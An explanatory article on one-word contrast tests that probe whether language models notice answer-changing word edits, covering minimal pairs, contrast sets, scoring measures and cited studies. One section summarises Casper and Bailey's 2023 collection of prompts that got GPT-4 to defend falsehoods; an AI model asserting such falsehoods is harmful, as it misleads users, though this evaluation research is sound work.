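# One-word contrast tests of factual claims in language models

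## What a one-word contrast test is

A one-word contrast test checks whether a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and similar chatbots, responds to a single word that matters. The tester writes two questions or statements that are the same except for one word (or a very short phrase), picks the word so that the correct answer differs between them, and compares the model's answers. Here is such a pair:

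- In what year did Marie Curie marry Pierre Curie?
- In what year did Marie Curie divorce Pierre Curie?

The answer to the first question is 1895. The second question has no correct year, because the Curies never divorced and were still married when Pierre died in 1906. A good reply says there was no divorce, and may add how the marriage ended. A model fails if it replies "1895", as though the question still contained the word "marry", or gives any other year. "1906" is perhaps a more misleading answer, since the marriage did end that year and a reader who half remembers the date may take it as confirmation. The pair is an invented illustration, not a test result, and a current model may well get both questions right.

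Two inputs of this sort form a contrast pair, with the marriage question as the original item and the divorce question as the edited item. "Marry" and "divorce" are relation words, meaning they specify which fact about the two people the questioner wants. Swapping one for the other is an answer-changing edit, while replacing "marry" with "wed" is an answer-preserving edit, which testers use as a control. The divorce question is also a false-premise question, because it assumes a divorce that never happened. People make mistakes on such questions too, an effect psychologists call the Moses illusion. A contrast pair need not contain a false premise. "What was the year of Marie Curie's birth?" and "What was the year of Marie Curie's death?" differ by one word, and both have answers (1867 and 1934).

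### How a model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software then picks one, either the most probable or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the computation again on the longer text. The probability of a whole answer made of tokens t₁, t₂ and so on is therefore a product:

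P(answer | question) = P(t₁ | question) × P(t₂ | question, t₁) × P(t₃ | question, t₁, t₂) × …

A language model gives no answer a probability of exactly zero. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about ungrammatical sentences, and it also holds for false ones. The test therefore depends on how the probabilities change when the word changes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "1895" has a probability of 0.9 as the first token after the marriage question. After the divorce question, that probability should fall sharply, and tokens that could begin a correction ("They", "Marie") should become more likely. If "1895" only drops to 0.4 and no other token has a higher probability, it remains the most likely start to the reply. If it drops to 0.1 and the software samples from these probabilities, about one reply in ten still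 begins with the wrong year, so a single correct reply does not show that the model will consistently avoid the error.

When a model has no document to read and no search engine, it has to produce a date such as 1895 from what it learned in training. This is called factual recall, and it can depend on wording, so some researchers don't count a fact as known after one correct answer. *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) starts with 1,500 factual questions from four existing collections and keeps a question for a given model only if the model correctly answers both the original wording and an independent paraphrase. This is meant to separate facts that a model loses under pressure from facts that it never produced reliably. The same precaution makes sense for the Curies, because if a model gives the wedding year in one phrasing and misses it in another, its failure on the divorce question is hard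 to attribute to the word "divorce".

Red-teaming means deliberately searching for inputs that make a model fail, in order to measure or fix the failure. Much of it involves trying to get around a model's refusals, for example by disguising a request for dangerous instructions. One-word contrast tests do not require this because they use questions that anyone might type. A false answer to one of these questions can therefore reach people who were not trying to provoke it.

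### From minimal pairs to contrast sets

The method is older than language models. To find out whether two sounds count as different in a language, linguists look for two words that differ only in that sound and have different meanings. "Sip" and "zip" show that s and z are separate units of English rather than two ways of pronouncing one unit. Linguists call such words a minimal pair, a term that already appeared in Kenneth Pike's handbook *Phonemics* in 1946.

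Computational linguists later applied the idea to whole sentences. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) credits work by Linzen and colleagues in 2016 with pioneering it for language models. Each pair contains one acceptable sentence and one unacceptable sentence, and the model is correct if it assigns the acceptable one the higher probability. Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019) built the best-known collection, *BLiMP*, which has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs each, such as "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim". A program generated the pairs from templates written by linguists. GPT-2, the strongest of the four models they tested, chose correctly in 81.5% of pairs, compared with 88.6% for individual human judges. People do not always agree on which sentence is acceptable, and *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) calls the acceptability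 label the weak point of the method.

Why compare two sentences at all, when one could simply ask whether a model finds a sentence improbable? Hu and colleagues give a formal answer. They treat the probability of a string s as the result of two hidden things, the message m that somebody wants to express and whether the wording follows the grammar (g = 1) or contains an error (g = 0):

P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) P(g | m) P(m), summed over all m and both values of g

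A grammatical sentence can have a low probability because few people would want to say it. GPT-2 gave "The moons emerge" a lower probability than the ungrammatical "The moon emerge", presumably because people on Earth write about one moon. The two sentences in a well-made minimal pair have nearly the same message, so the probability of the message, P(m), hardly affects the comparison, and the remaining difference reflects the grammar.

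Comparing the probabilities of the two Curie questions, however, would reveal little about factual recall. Replacing "marry" with "divorce" deliberately changes the meaning, and the divorce question may be improbable merely because nobody asks it. The tester has to judge the model's answer to each question against the facts.

That is closer to the design that Gardner, Artzi and colleagues (2020) proposed for test data in general in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. They argued that ordinary test sets contain accidental clues. In one well-known dataset, where the task is to say whether one sentence follows from another, the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never occur in examples where it does follow. A model can learn such a pattern in training and use it to score well on the test, because the test items come from the same source. Gardner and colleagues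 had experts, in most cases the people who had built the dataset, slightly alter test items by hand, usually so that the correct label changed. The clues mostly remain after a small edit, so a model that relies on them gives its old answer, which is wrong when the label has changed.

Some of the edits changed a single word. "Should uniforms be worn at school" became "Should uniforms be banned at school", which turns an argument against the first claim into an argument for the second. In a sentence about an astronaut's career, "once she was picked" became "before she was picked", which reverses the order of two events. The experts wrote the edits without using a model, so that the items would not be tailored to one system's weaknesses. An edit took one to three minutes for most datasets.

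A contrast set consists of an original item and its edited versions. Formally, a contrast set around an item x is a sample of items x′ within some small distance of x, each with its correct label y′, though in practice the experts judged this distance rather than measuring it. Contrast consistency is the share of sets in which a model answers every item correctly, including the original. With one edited item per original, this is pair accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model answers both items correctly.

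The team did this for ten datasets and tested a model on each that was at or near the best of its time.

| Dataset | Task | Original test | Edited items | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLVR2 | Is a sentence about two photographs true? | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| IMDb | Is a film review positive or negative? | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| MATRES | Which of two events came first? | 73.2 | 63.3 | 40.6 |
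| UD English | What does a prepositional phrase belong to? | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |
| PERSPECTRUM | Is an argument for or against a claim? | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| DROP | Questions that need counting or arithmetic over a paragraph | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| Quoref | Questions that turn on whom a pronoun refers to | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 |
| ROPES | Applying a background passage to a new situation | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 |
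| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions about a paragraph | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| MC-TACO | How long, how often or in what order things happen | 38.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 |

The drops range from 4.6 to 25.7 points. They are not comparable across rows, because some rows report accuracy and others exact match or word overlap, and the sets differ in size (BoolQ has nearly five edited items per set, IMDb one).

In the parsing row (UD English), the task is to decide whether a phrase beginning with "with" belongs to "talks" or to "demanded", in sentences like "They demanded talks with local US commanders" and "They demanded talks with great urgency". The parser got 64.7% of the original sentences right and 46.0% of the edited ones. If its errors had been independent, it would have got both sentences right in about 30% of pairs. It got both right in only 17.3%, and exactly one right in about 76%. A parser that attaches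 the phrase the same way in both sentences gets exactly one right, and Gardner and colleagues conclude that theirs was almost always unable to change its attachment when the words changed. This is the grammatical counterpart of answering "1895" twice, and the average score alone would not have shown it.

It is unlikely that the model scored lower on the edited items mainly because they were harder. Researchers who had not written the items took the tests for four of the datasets, and their scores fell by between 0.4 and 6.8 points. On Quoref, where they lost the most, the model lost 15.1. These researchers specialize in language processing, however, so they are not average readers.

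The models were small systems from 2018 to 2020, each with extra training for its one task, so their scores are not evidence about the models of 2026. Most of the ten tasks also supplied the text or pictures that contained the answer, so they tested reading more than factual recall. The design has lasted, and so has its limit. Gardner and colleagues note that a contrast set can show that a model goes wrong near some item but cannot confirm that the model is right there, because nobody can write down all the possible edits.

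### Changing when it should, and staying the same when it should

A tester can check whether the answer changes when the facts require it, and whether it stays the same when they don't. A model can easily pass either check alone for bad reasons. A model that replied "1895" to every question about the Curies would pass every paraphrase of the marriage question. One that named a random year each time would nearly always change its answer between "marry" and "divorce". Neither check is very informative without the other, so contrast tests need control paraphrases.

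Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, named two faults. An overly sensitive model treats inputs with the same meaning as different, and an overly stable model treats inputs with different meanings as the same. Their example of the second fault is treating "Tesla moved to the city of Chicago in 1880" and "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881" as the same. If a passage says that Tesla moved to Prague in 1880 and the Tadakatsu sentence is added at the end, a system that overlooks the changed name and year may answer Chicago when asked where Tesla moved that year. Distracting sentences of this kind cut the average score of sixteen systems of the time from 75.4 to 36.4.

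*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) built the distinction into a testing procedure, with invariance tests, where the output should stay the same, and directional tests, where it should change in a known way. The paper also used simple test items, including some one-word contrast pairs. Two models, BERT and RoBERTa, had scored above 91% at judging whether two questions mean the same thing. When they compared "Is it unhealthy to eat after 10pm?" with the same question about eating before 10pm, BERT failed 98% of the pairs of this type and RoBERTa failed 34.4%. On questions about a person's life before or after "becoming an agent", BERT failed every time and RoBERTa never did. RoBERTa's failure rate differed even though both templates contrasted "before" with "after", so a result from one template is weak evidence about how a model handles the words themselves.

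More recent work finds both faults. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) gave a range of models paraphrased versions of multiple-choice questions, and on average the same model gave more than one answer to 15% to 30% of the questions. *perturber* (2026) records cases in which a typo or a doubled space changed a model's choice from correct to wrong. These cases were selected, so they don't show how often this happens, but they are a reason not to attribute every changed answer to the changed word.

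By contrast, in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) gave six frontier models altered programming tasks and ran the resulting code against the original tests. The code still passed in 85% of cases when 90% of the prompt was deleted. The models may have recognised a familiar exercise from the remaining text and supplied its usual solution. Ismailov and Asanova also report that the models often ignored edits that changed the meaning.

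Writing a fair answer-changing edit can be hard because changing one word may make the prompt contradict itself. For example, one prompt in *LANTERN* (2026) demands a reply "in all lowercase letters" and adds that no capital letters are allowed. The edit changes "capital" to "lowercase" in the second demand but leaves the first unchanged, so no ordinary English reply can satisfy both. A model that still replies in lowercase has obeyed one of two contradictory instructions, and it would be odd to count that as overlooking a word.

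Reducing one of the two faults may make the other worse. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) found in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* that defences which made image classifiers less sensitive to meaningless changes also made them worse at noticing small changes that altered what the picture showed. This result is about images and only suggests that language models might have the same problem.

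Every year is a wrong answer to the divorce question, so a model has to do more than change its answer. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026), which uses school-style mathematics problems, requires a reliable model to stay steady under rewording and to refuse or give a warning when a question has no answer. A model that moved from "1895" to "1903" would have responded to the changed word but still asserted a divorce that never took place.

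## How contrast pairs are built and checked

Anyone can write the Curie pair in seconds, but making it a fair test takes longer. The tester must start from a checkable fact, pick a word that changes the answer, find the new answer in a reliable source, and add questions that help explain a failure.

### From a fact to a pair

Each fact needs a single correct answer and a source for it. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) takes its facts from Wikidata, a volunteer-run public database, and leaves out relations whose answers can be given at different levels of detail. For example, a model can give a location as a city, a state or a country, and a scorer expecting "Warsaw" might mark "Poland" wrong. But the paper's list of relations includes "spouse", which has more than one correct answer for anyone who has remarried. Asking for the year in which two named people married avoids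 this problem, unless they married each other more than once. A question may also fail to identify its subject; for example, many songs share a title.

Next, the tester chooses the word to change. Changing a word does not always change the answer. *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models* (2026), a study of search software, replaces one relation with another from a table. The researchers removed replacements that were invalid or too close in meaning, but "is located in" was among the replacements they kept for "capital of". Paris is both the capital of France and located in France, so in a test of factual recall this edit would turn one true claim into another. Replacing "marry" with "divorce" has the same weakness for couples who did both, if the question is only whether the event happened.

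The tester then writes the edited item, changing nothing else. English grammar sometimes requires a second change, as when "married to" becomes "divorced from". Software can also change too much. In *KG-FPQ* (Zhu, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), a program replaced one name in each question. It turned "Is Daredevil present in the work Daredevil?" into a question about whether Czechoslovakia is present in the work Czechoslovakia, because the character and the work have the same name.

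The tester should take the correct answer to the edited item from a source, rather than infer it from the original answer or ask a model for it. For example, a question in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam for language models, asks how many men Elizabeth Taylor has been divorced from, and the official answer is seven. *MixEval* (2024) lists her eight marriages to seven men and notes that one husband, Michael Todd, died in a plane crash, so she divorced six men. One model answered six and was marked wrong. Taylor did have seven divorces, two of them from Burton, so the question's writer may have counted divorces instead of men. The Curie pair needs the same care, because an unchecked answer key might wrongly accept 1906.

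Finally, someone who did not write the edited item should read it, answer it from the source, and say whether it is natural English with only one reasonable meaning. Zhu and colleagues found the question "Is John Lennon languages spoken English?" in a trial batch. If a model answers it incorrectly, the grammar may be the cause.

### Kinds of edit

*Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) lists 19 ways to corrupt a claim. Several change only a word or two, such as using a wrong date, number or name, or adding a negation. Others, such as inserting an off-topic claim, change too much for a contrast pair. The edits that suit a one-word test fall into five groups. In the table below, the Lennon example comes from Zhu and colleagues, the sentences about robots and a lawsuit come from *FLUKE* (Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues, 2025), and the two about Marie Curie are invented.

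| Kind of edit | Original | Edited | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation word | Marie Curie married Pierre Curie | Marie Curie divorced Pierre Curie | Both relations may hold |
| Named entity | John Lennon died in New York City | John Lennon died in Liverpool | The new name may also be correct |
| Negation | They were afraid of the robots | They were not afraid of the robots | The answer may not depend on the negated part |
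| Quantity or date | Marie Curie won two Nobel Prizes | Marie Curie won three Nobel Prizes | A smaller number may still be true, since anyone who won two also won one |
| Order of roles | Bob sued Bill | Bill sued Bob | Some verbs, such as "married", mean the same in both directions |

A tester cannot tell from the kind of edit alone whether the correct answer has changed. Otmakhova and colleagues had people relabel the altered items. Adding a negation changed the correct label for 53% of film-review sentences being classified as positive or negative. Swapping two names changed it for 82% of items where the task was to identify the person a pronoun refers to, but for only 33% of items where the task was to decide whether a speaker in a dialogue had contradicted the conversation. A tester who assumed that every swap changed the answer would have mislabeled about two-thirds of those dialogues.

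Swapping roles can also make a sentence implausible. *CxMP* (2026) gives the example "The student taught the teacher English". A model that can follow word order may still misread this sentence because teachers usually do the teaching. Using two personal names, as in the lawsuit example, reduces this problem because neither person is more likely to sue.

Changing the date in a claim can produce several edits of one fact. *Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (2025) sets a strict standard, counting a model's knowledge of a fact as robust only if the model never makes an error when the date changes. For example, the model would have to accept that the Curies were a married couple in 1900 and reject the same claim for 1890 and for 1910.

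### Four ways to ask about one fact

A tester can put the same claim to a model in different forms. Here is the edited Curie item in four of them:

- A statement to judge: "Marie Curie divorced Pierre Curie. True or false?" (False.)
- A sentence to complete: "Marie Curie divorced Pierre Curie in the year" (No year is correct.)
- A direct question: "Did Marie Curie divorce Pierre Curie?" (No.)
- A question that assumes the claim: "In what year did Marie Curie divorce Pierre Curie?" (A correct reply says that they did not divorce.)

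True-or-false and yes-or-no questions are easy to score, but a model that guesses will be right about half the time. Sentence completion suits models without chat training, which continue a text rather than answer questions. It works poorly for testing a divorce that never happened, because a year is almost the only natural way to continue the sentence. It works better for a couple with both a marriage date and a divorce date.

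The form of the question makes a large difference to the results. Zhu and colleagues asked models "Did John Lennon die in Liverpool?" and "Where in Liverpool did John Lennon die?" On questions about the arts in which the false name was closest to the truth, the eight models that took both tests averaged 66% on the yes-or-no questions and 48% on the open ones. Qwen1.5-14B-Chat fell from 80.6% to 38.9%. These models date from 2023 and 2024, but the comparison is a reason not to assume that a model that correctly answers "No" will also correct a question that assumes the falsehood.

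### A worked probe set

No published test appears to use the swap between marrying and divorcing, so the set described here is only an illustration. It has three couples, and asks about each couple's marriage and divorce in two wordings, which makes twelve questions:

- In what year did Marie Curie marry (or divorce) Pierre Curie?
- In what year did Marie and Pierre Curie get married (or divorced)?

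The second couple is Charles and Diana, who married in 1981 and divorced in 1996. They separated in 1992, so the tester should decide in advance to count 1992 as wrong. The third couple is obscure, perhaps taken from an old parish register that shows they stayed married until one of them died. A model has probably never encountered them, so "I don't know" is a good answer to both questions.

The table below shows how three imaginary models with different faults might reply.

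| Question | Correct answer | Overlooks "divorce" | Denies every divorce | Always supplies a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curies, marriage | 1895 | 1895 | 1895 | 1895 |
| Curies, divorce | Never divorced | 1895 | Never divorced | 1903 |
| Charles and Diana, marriage | 1981 | 1981 | 1981 | 1981 |
| Charles and Diana, divorce | 1996 | 1981 | Never divorced | 1996 |
| Obscure couple, marriage | The recorded year, or "I don't know" | "I don't know" | "I don't know" | 1868 |
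| Obscure couple, divorce | Never divorced, or "I don't know" | "I don't know" | Never divorced | 1874 |

The marriage questions rule out the possibility that the model simply doesn't know about the couple. *Context or Knowledge* (2026) uses a similar check and includes, for each model, only the facts that model recalls well enough.

A model that has merely learned to deny divorces gets the Curie pair right, and only a couple who did divorce, such as Charles and Diana, can expose it. This second pair also helps explain why a model fails on the Curies. A model that answers 1981, the year of the wedding, to both questions about Charles and Diana is probably overlooking the relation word. If it correctly answers 1996 for their divorce but invents a year for the Curies, it can respond to "divorce" but has trouble with the false premise that the Curies divorced.

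The question about the obscure couple tests whether the model guesses indiscriminately. In *Down the AI-sle*, Al-Sibai, an unmarried journalist, describes asking Google's chatbot Gemini about a spouse and getting a husband's name in reply. A model that does this will supply a year for almost any couple, so a false year for the Curies' divorce may have nothing to do with their fame or their wedding. If the model answers that it has no information about the obscure couple but still gives "1895" for the Curies' divorce, it is more likely that the well-known wedding date has displaced the right answer.

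The second wording rules out the possibility that one phrase caused the failure. *Information Anxiety in Large Language Models* (2024) uses ten wordings for each relation, such as "What is the place of birth for [person]?" and "Where was [person] born?", after checking that all ten have the same answer. The check is needed because a loose paraphrase can change the question. For example, replacing "When did the Curies divorce?" with "When did the Curies' marriage end?" turns a question with a false premise into one with a correct answer, 1906, the year Pierre Curie died. *AtomEval* (2026) counts a rewritten false claim only if the same evidence still refutes it for the same reason.

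Three couples are far too few to measure how often a model fails. They also differ in ways that the controls do not remove. Newspapers all over the world reported Charles and Diana's divorce, but hardly anyone has had a reason to write that the Curies stayed married. A real test would need many similarly famous couples of each kind.

### Making pairs in large numbers

Researchers have made larger collections by writing the items themselves, altering database entries, and asking a language model to write the edits.

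| Collection | Who or what makes the edits | Size | Main checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CREAK* contrast set | Researchers | 200 claims, later 500 | Researchers judged claims that colleagues had written |
| *KG-FPQ* | A program that swaps names | About 178,000 questions | A trial with 1,000 facts, then review by hand |
| *FLUKE* | GPT-4o | About 9,400 altered items | A limit on the size of the edit, then human judges |

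For *CREAK* (2021), Onoe, Zhang and colleagues paid 684 people to write about 13,000 claims that test factual knowledge together with common sense. Each writer chose a subject from a list of five and wrote one true sentence and one false sentence about it, with an explanation for each. Onoe and colleagues told the writers not to write damaging falsehoods about real people, and later read all the claims meant for evaluation and removed about 18%, including "It is very fun to be audited" (ambiguous) and a false report of the novelist Dan Brown's death (offensive).

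A writer's two sentences could be completely different, so they did not form contrast pairs. The researchers therefore took 100 claims and wrote a true and a false version of each, changing as little as they could. In "The Beatles released their first album on vinyl", they replaced "vinyl" with "Spotify". Some changes were larger, such as when a nun's vow "to remain unmarried and have no children" became a vow to marry a priest and raise their children in the church. *Don't Let It Hallucinate* (2025) reports a later set of 500 claims, half of them true.

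On the original 200, the best model without access to documents judged 70.0% of claims correctly, compared with 85.1% on the ordinary test. Guessing would give 50%, and the people who took the test averaged 92.2%. Onoe and colleagues also deleted the names of people, places and things from the claims and trained a model on what was left. That model still got 67.3% of the ordinary test right, but only 52.0% of the contrast set. The remaining words must have given away many of the answers on the ordinary test, which helps to explain the gap between the best model's two scores.

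*KG-FPQ* is much larger because it starts from a knowledge graph, a database that stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as (John Lennon, place of death, New York City). Zhu and colleagues took 14,860 of these triples from a part of Wikidata and had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 turn them into questions. A program then replaced each true object with six false ones, some closer to the truth than others. Liverpool, for example, is a city like New York and is linked to Lennon in the graph, while the *Mona Lisa* is not a city and has no link to him. Models made more errors on the closer replacements. Ten models correctly answered "No" to 69.8% of the yes-or-no arts questions with replacements like Liverpool, and to 87.9% of those with replacements like the *Mona Lisa*. For GPT-4 the figures were 87.4% and 98.8%.

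Before asking a false question, Zhu and colleagues asked the true version and continued only if the model answered "Yes". This is a sensible way to check that the model knows the fact, but the correct answer was "Yes" to every true question and "No" to every false one, so a model that tended to say "No" could appear to be judging the claims carefully. Llama2-13B-Chat did very well on the false questions but answered "Yes" to fewer than half of the true ones. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of bias affects their results.

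The database causes a different problem, because an entry can record a marriage that has since ended. One example in the instructions to GPT-3.5 turns the entry (Steven Spielberg, spouse, Amy Irving) into "Is Steven Spielberg married to Amy Irving?" The scoring rule would count "Yes" as correct, but Spielberg and Irving divorced in 1989, so a model that correctly answered "No" would lose the point. *KG-FPQ* never changes the relation word, so it has no questions that swap "married" for "divorced".

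For *FLUKE*, Otmakhova and colleagues had GPT-4o alter existing test items in 17 ways, with about 100 items for each kind of edit in each task. They discarded items whose edit distance was larger than expected. Edit distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into another, so it doesn't measure changes in meaning. Changing "marry" to "divorce" takes six steps and changing it to "wed" takes five, but only the first changes the question's meaning.

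For four of the six tasks, paid annotators judged whether GPT-4o had made the requested change in fluent English. They accepted 93% of the style changes, 73% of the negations and 59% of the role swaps. Other annotators then labeled the items without seeing the original labels, and the researchers dropped items that had no clear answer. For the other two tasks, school mathematics and instruction following, the researchers checked the items themselves and used only the kinds of edit that had proved reliable.

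Negation caused the most trouble in both of those tasks. GPT-5, one of the two newest models tested, got exactly one item right in 7% of the mathematics pairs with a negation, compared with an average of 1.6% over all kinds of edit. In the instruction-following task, the figure for negation was 23%. Each figure is based on about 100 pairs, so small differences mean little. The prompts supplied the information needed, so these tasks did not test factual recall.

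GPT-4o wrote the edits and was also one of the models tested, which might have given it an advantage. Otmakhova and colleagues found no significant correlation between how well it wrote a type of edit and how well it handled that type when tested.

### Falsehoods that worked on GPT-4 in 2023

The choice of fact also affects how hard an item is. Casper and Bailey (2023), in *Examples of Prompts that Make GPT-4 Output Falsehoods*, collected 104 prompts in 18 categories and tested them on the May 2023 version of GPT-4. In one category, they asked it to defend a false claim, such as that Mexico leads the world in mango production. GPT-4 usually refuted obvious falsehoods, such as that the moon landing was fake. When the subject was very obscure, it replied that it lacked the knowledge to comment. The prompts that got it to defend a falsehood were about subjects on which it had some information,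 but not enough to detect the error.

A prompt by Casper and Bailey comes close to a one-word contrast test. It changes the Monty Hall problem, in which a contestant picks one of three closed doors, the host opens another to reveal a goat, and the contestant is more likely to win the car by switching to the remaining door. Their version makes the doors "transparent", so the contestant can see where the car is and the usual advice no longer applies.

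Casper and Bailey described their informal method as "just-messing-around". Their collection contains only prompts that worked, so it gives no failure rate, and they say they often could not tell whether GPT-4 lacked the right answer or had it and gave another. Later work on novels offers some support for the idea that partly true claims are harder to reject. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024) asked readers to write true and false claims about books, because models struggled most with false claims that contained some truth. In its example of such a claim, a woman marries "despite" her romance with another man, but the romance began after the wedding.

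Casper and Bailey originally had another category of prompts, which led GPT-4 to make up quotations from films and politicians. When they retested those prompts on a newer version, none of them produced made-up quotations. Anyone who reports a result for a contrast pair should therefore record the model's version and the date of the test.

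## How answers are scored and compared with a baseline

To measure how often a model fails, the tester has to run every pair, including those the model gets right, and decide what to count.

### Item accuracy, pair accuracy and flip rate

For pair i of N contrast pairs, oᵢ is 1 if the model answers the original item correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and eᵢ is defined the same way for the edited item.

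- Item accuracy = (Σ oᵢ + Σ eᵢ) / 2N
- Pair accuracy = Σ oᵢeᵢ / N
- Flip rate = (number of pairs in which the two answers differ) / N

The product oᵢeᵢ is 1 only when both answers are right. The flip rate measures how often the answer changes, whether or not either answer is right.

Suppose a model gets 90% of the original items right and 70% of the edited ones, which makes its item accuracy 80%. In 100 pairs it has made 10 mistakes on originals and 30 on edited items. If no pair contains two mistakes, 40 pairs contain one, and pair accuracy is 60%. If all 10 mistakes on originals fall in pairs where the edited answer is also wrong, only 30 pairs contain a mistake, and pair accuracy is 70%. If mistakes on the two members were unrelated, it would be about 0.9 × 0.7, or 63%. Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, give the general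 rule for two accuracies A₀ and A₁:

max(0, A₀ + A₁ − 1) ≤ pair accuracy ≤ min(A₀, A₁)

They state it for pairs whose members have the same correct answer, but it also holds for edits that change the correct answer, because it depends only on which answers are right.

Their own test shows how many inconsistent answers an average score can conceal. They gave models a list of who stood in front of whom in a line and asked whether one person was in front of another. They then shuffled the list and reworded some entries, turning "Amy is in front of Bob" into "Bob is behind Amy", which leaves the order of the line unchanged. With 1,024 people in the line, GPT-4.1 answered 77.5% of the original questions correctly, but got both versions right in only 56.8% of the pairs with two readable answers. GPT-5-mini got exactly one version right in 32.9% of pairs. Its accuracy averaged over all lengths was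 still similar on the original (70.0%) and reworded (72.0%) versions, because it gained about as many correct answers after the rewording as it lost.

Whether a given pair accuracy is high or low depends on how accurate the model is in the first place. Johnson and Marasović (2023), in *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?*, compare a model with an imaginary one that has the same number of correct answers scattered at random. If there are n pairs and a correct answers, the correct answers can fall on the 2n items in C(2n, a) ways, where C(x, y) is the number of ways to choose y things from x. The number of ways that produce exactly c fully correct pairs is:

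C(n, c) × C(n − c, a − 2c) × 2^(a − 2c)

The first factor counts the ways to choose the fully correct pairs, the second counts the ways to choose the pairs with one correct answer, and the third counts the ways to choose which member of each of those pairs is correct. For example, two correct answers can be arranged across two pairs in six ways. Two of these arrangements have one fully correct pair, and the other four have one correct answer in each pair. Relative consistency is the share of arrangements with at most as many fully correct pairs as the model achieved.

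Johnson and Marasović calculated relative consistency for two models that Gardner and colleagues had tested. The two models had almost identical pair accuracy, 17.3% for the parser that attached prepositional phrases and 17.6% for the model tested on ROPES. The parser's relative consistency was close to 0%, while the ROPES model's was 97.8%. The parser gave more correct answers overall, but most of them were in pairs where it got the other item wrong. The calculation assumes that all items are equally difficult, which Johnson and Marasović acknowledge is untrue in practice.

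### Guessing and one-sided answers

When each pair consists of a true and a false version of one claim, a model can reach 50% item accuracy without using the claims.

| Way of answering | Item accuracy | Pair accuracy | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "true" | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| An independent coin toss for each item | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| Always right | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Always wrong | 0% | 0% | 100% |

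More generally, a model that answers "true" with probability q, whatever the claim, gets both members of a pair right with probability q(1 − q), which is at most 25%. A flip rate should be read alongside an answer key because a model that is always wrong changes its answer as often as one that is always right, as the last two rows of the table show. Jiang and Zhai prove the corresponding point for paraphrases, where a model that never changes its answer may be right or wrong both times.

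Some models come close to answering "true" every time. *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (2026) tested multimodal models on true-or-false statements about where things are in an image. When "true" was option A and "false" was option B, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered "true" to 74% of the statements and LLaVA-NeXT-7B to 79%. When the options changed places, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered "true" to 98.5%, while LLaVA-NeXT-7B answered "false", which was now option A, to 85%. LLaVA-1.5-7B favored the word "true", and LLaVA-NeXT-7B favored option A. A tester who used only one order could not have told these two biases apart.

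Other models tend to answer "no" instead. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found this bias on questions in English, whatever "no" implied. Averaging accuracy across "yes" and "no" questions can hide the bias. A model that gets 98% right when the correct answer is "no" and 10% right when it is "yes" averages 54%, which looks like guessing. For this reason, *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports the lower of the two accuracies, which would be 10% here.

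### Likelihood, forced choice and free generation

All of these measures depend on what counts as the model's answer. Likelihood scoring doesn't require the model to write one. The tester checks whether the model gives a true text a higher probability than one or more false versions. *BLiMP* uses the same method to compare grammatical and ungrammatical sentences.

FACTOR, a test from 2023, works this way. Muhlgay, Ram and colleagues (2023), in *Generating Benchmarks for Factuality Evaluation of Language Models*, took passages from Wikipedia, news articles and expert answers, and had a language model write three false versions of one sentence in each passage. Many of the changes were small, such as "became" to "declined the position of", or "after" to "before". The score of a completion c, given the preceding text t, is its average log-probability per token:

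score(c) = log p(c | t) / |c|

Here |c| is the number of tokens in c. Dividing by |c| adjusts for length, since each additional token multiplies the probability by a number below one. Suppose a five-token completion has a probability of 0.5 per token and an eight-token completion has 0.55 per token. Their total probabilities are about 0.031 and 0.008, so the shorter completion has the higher total even though the longer one is more probable per token.

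The best scores in 2023 were 58.0% on Wikipedia, 68.1% on news and 55.9% on the expert answers, compared with 25% for guessing. These models are now of historical interest, but Muhlgay and colleagues also pointed out a problem that still applies to pairs about marriages. If a test changes the divorce date in "They got married in 2010 and divorced in 2017" to 2009, a model can reject the altered sentence without any information about the couple, because a divorce cannot come before the wedding.

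They also checked whether likelihood scores predict what a model writes. Two models continued a passage from just before the point where the true and false versions diverge, and people judged whether each continuation stated the fact correctly. More than half of the continuations did not address the fact and are excluded from the percentages here. When OPT-66B, the larger model, had ranked the true version above the false one, 46.6% of its relevant continuations were true, compared with 4.6% when it had ranked the false version higher. The ranking was therefore informative, but more than half of the relevant continuations were false even when the ranking was right.

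A text's likelihood also depends on how common its words are and how it is phrased. Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Truth in Contrast*, try to remove these influences by keeping the claim y fixed and changing what comes before it:

evidence(y) = log p(y | introduced as factual) − log p(y | introduced as non-factual)

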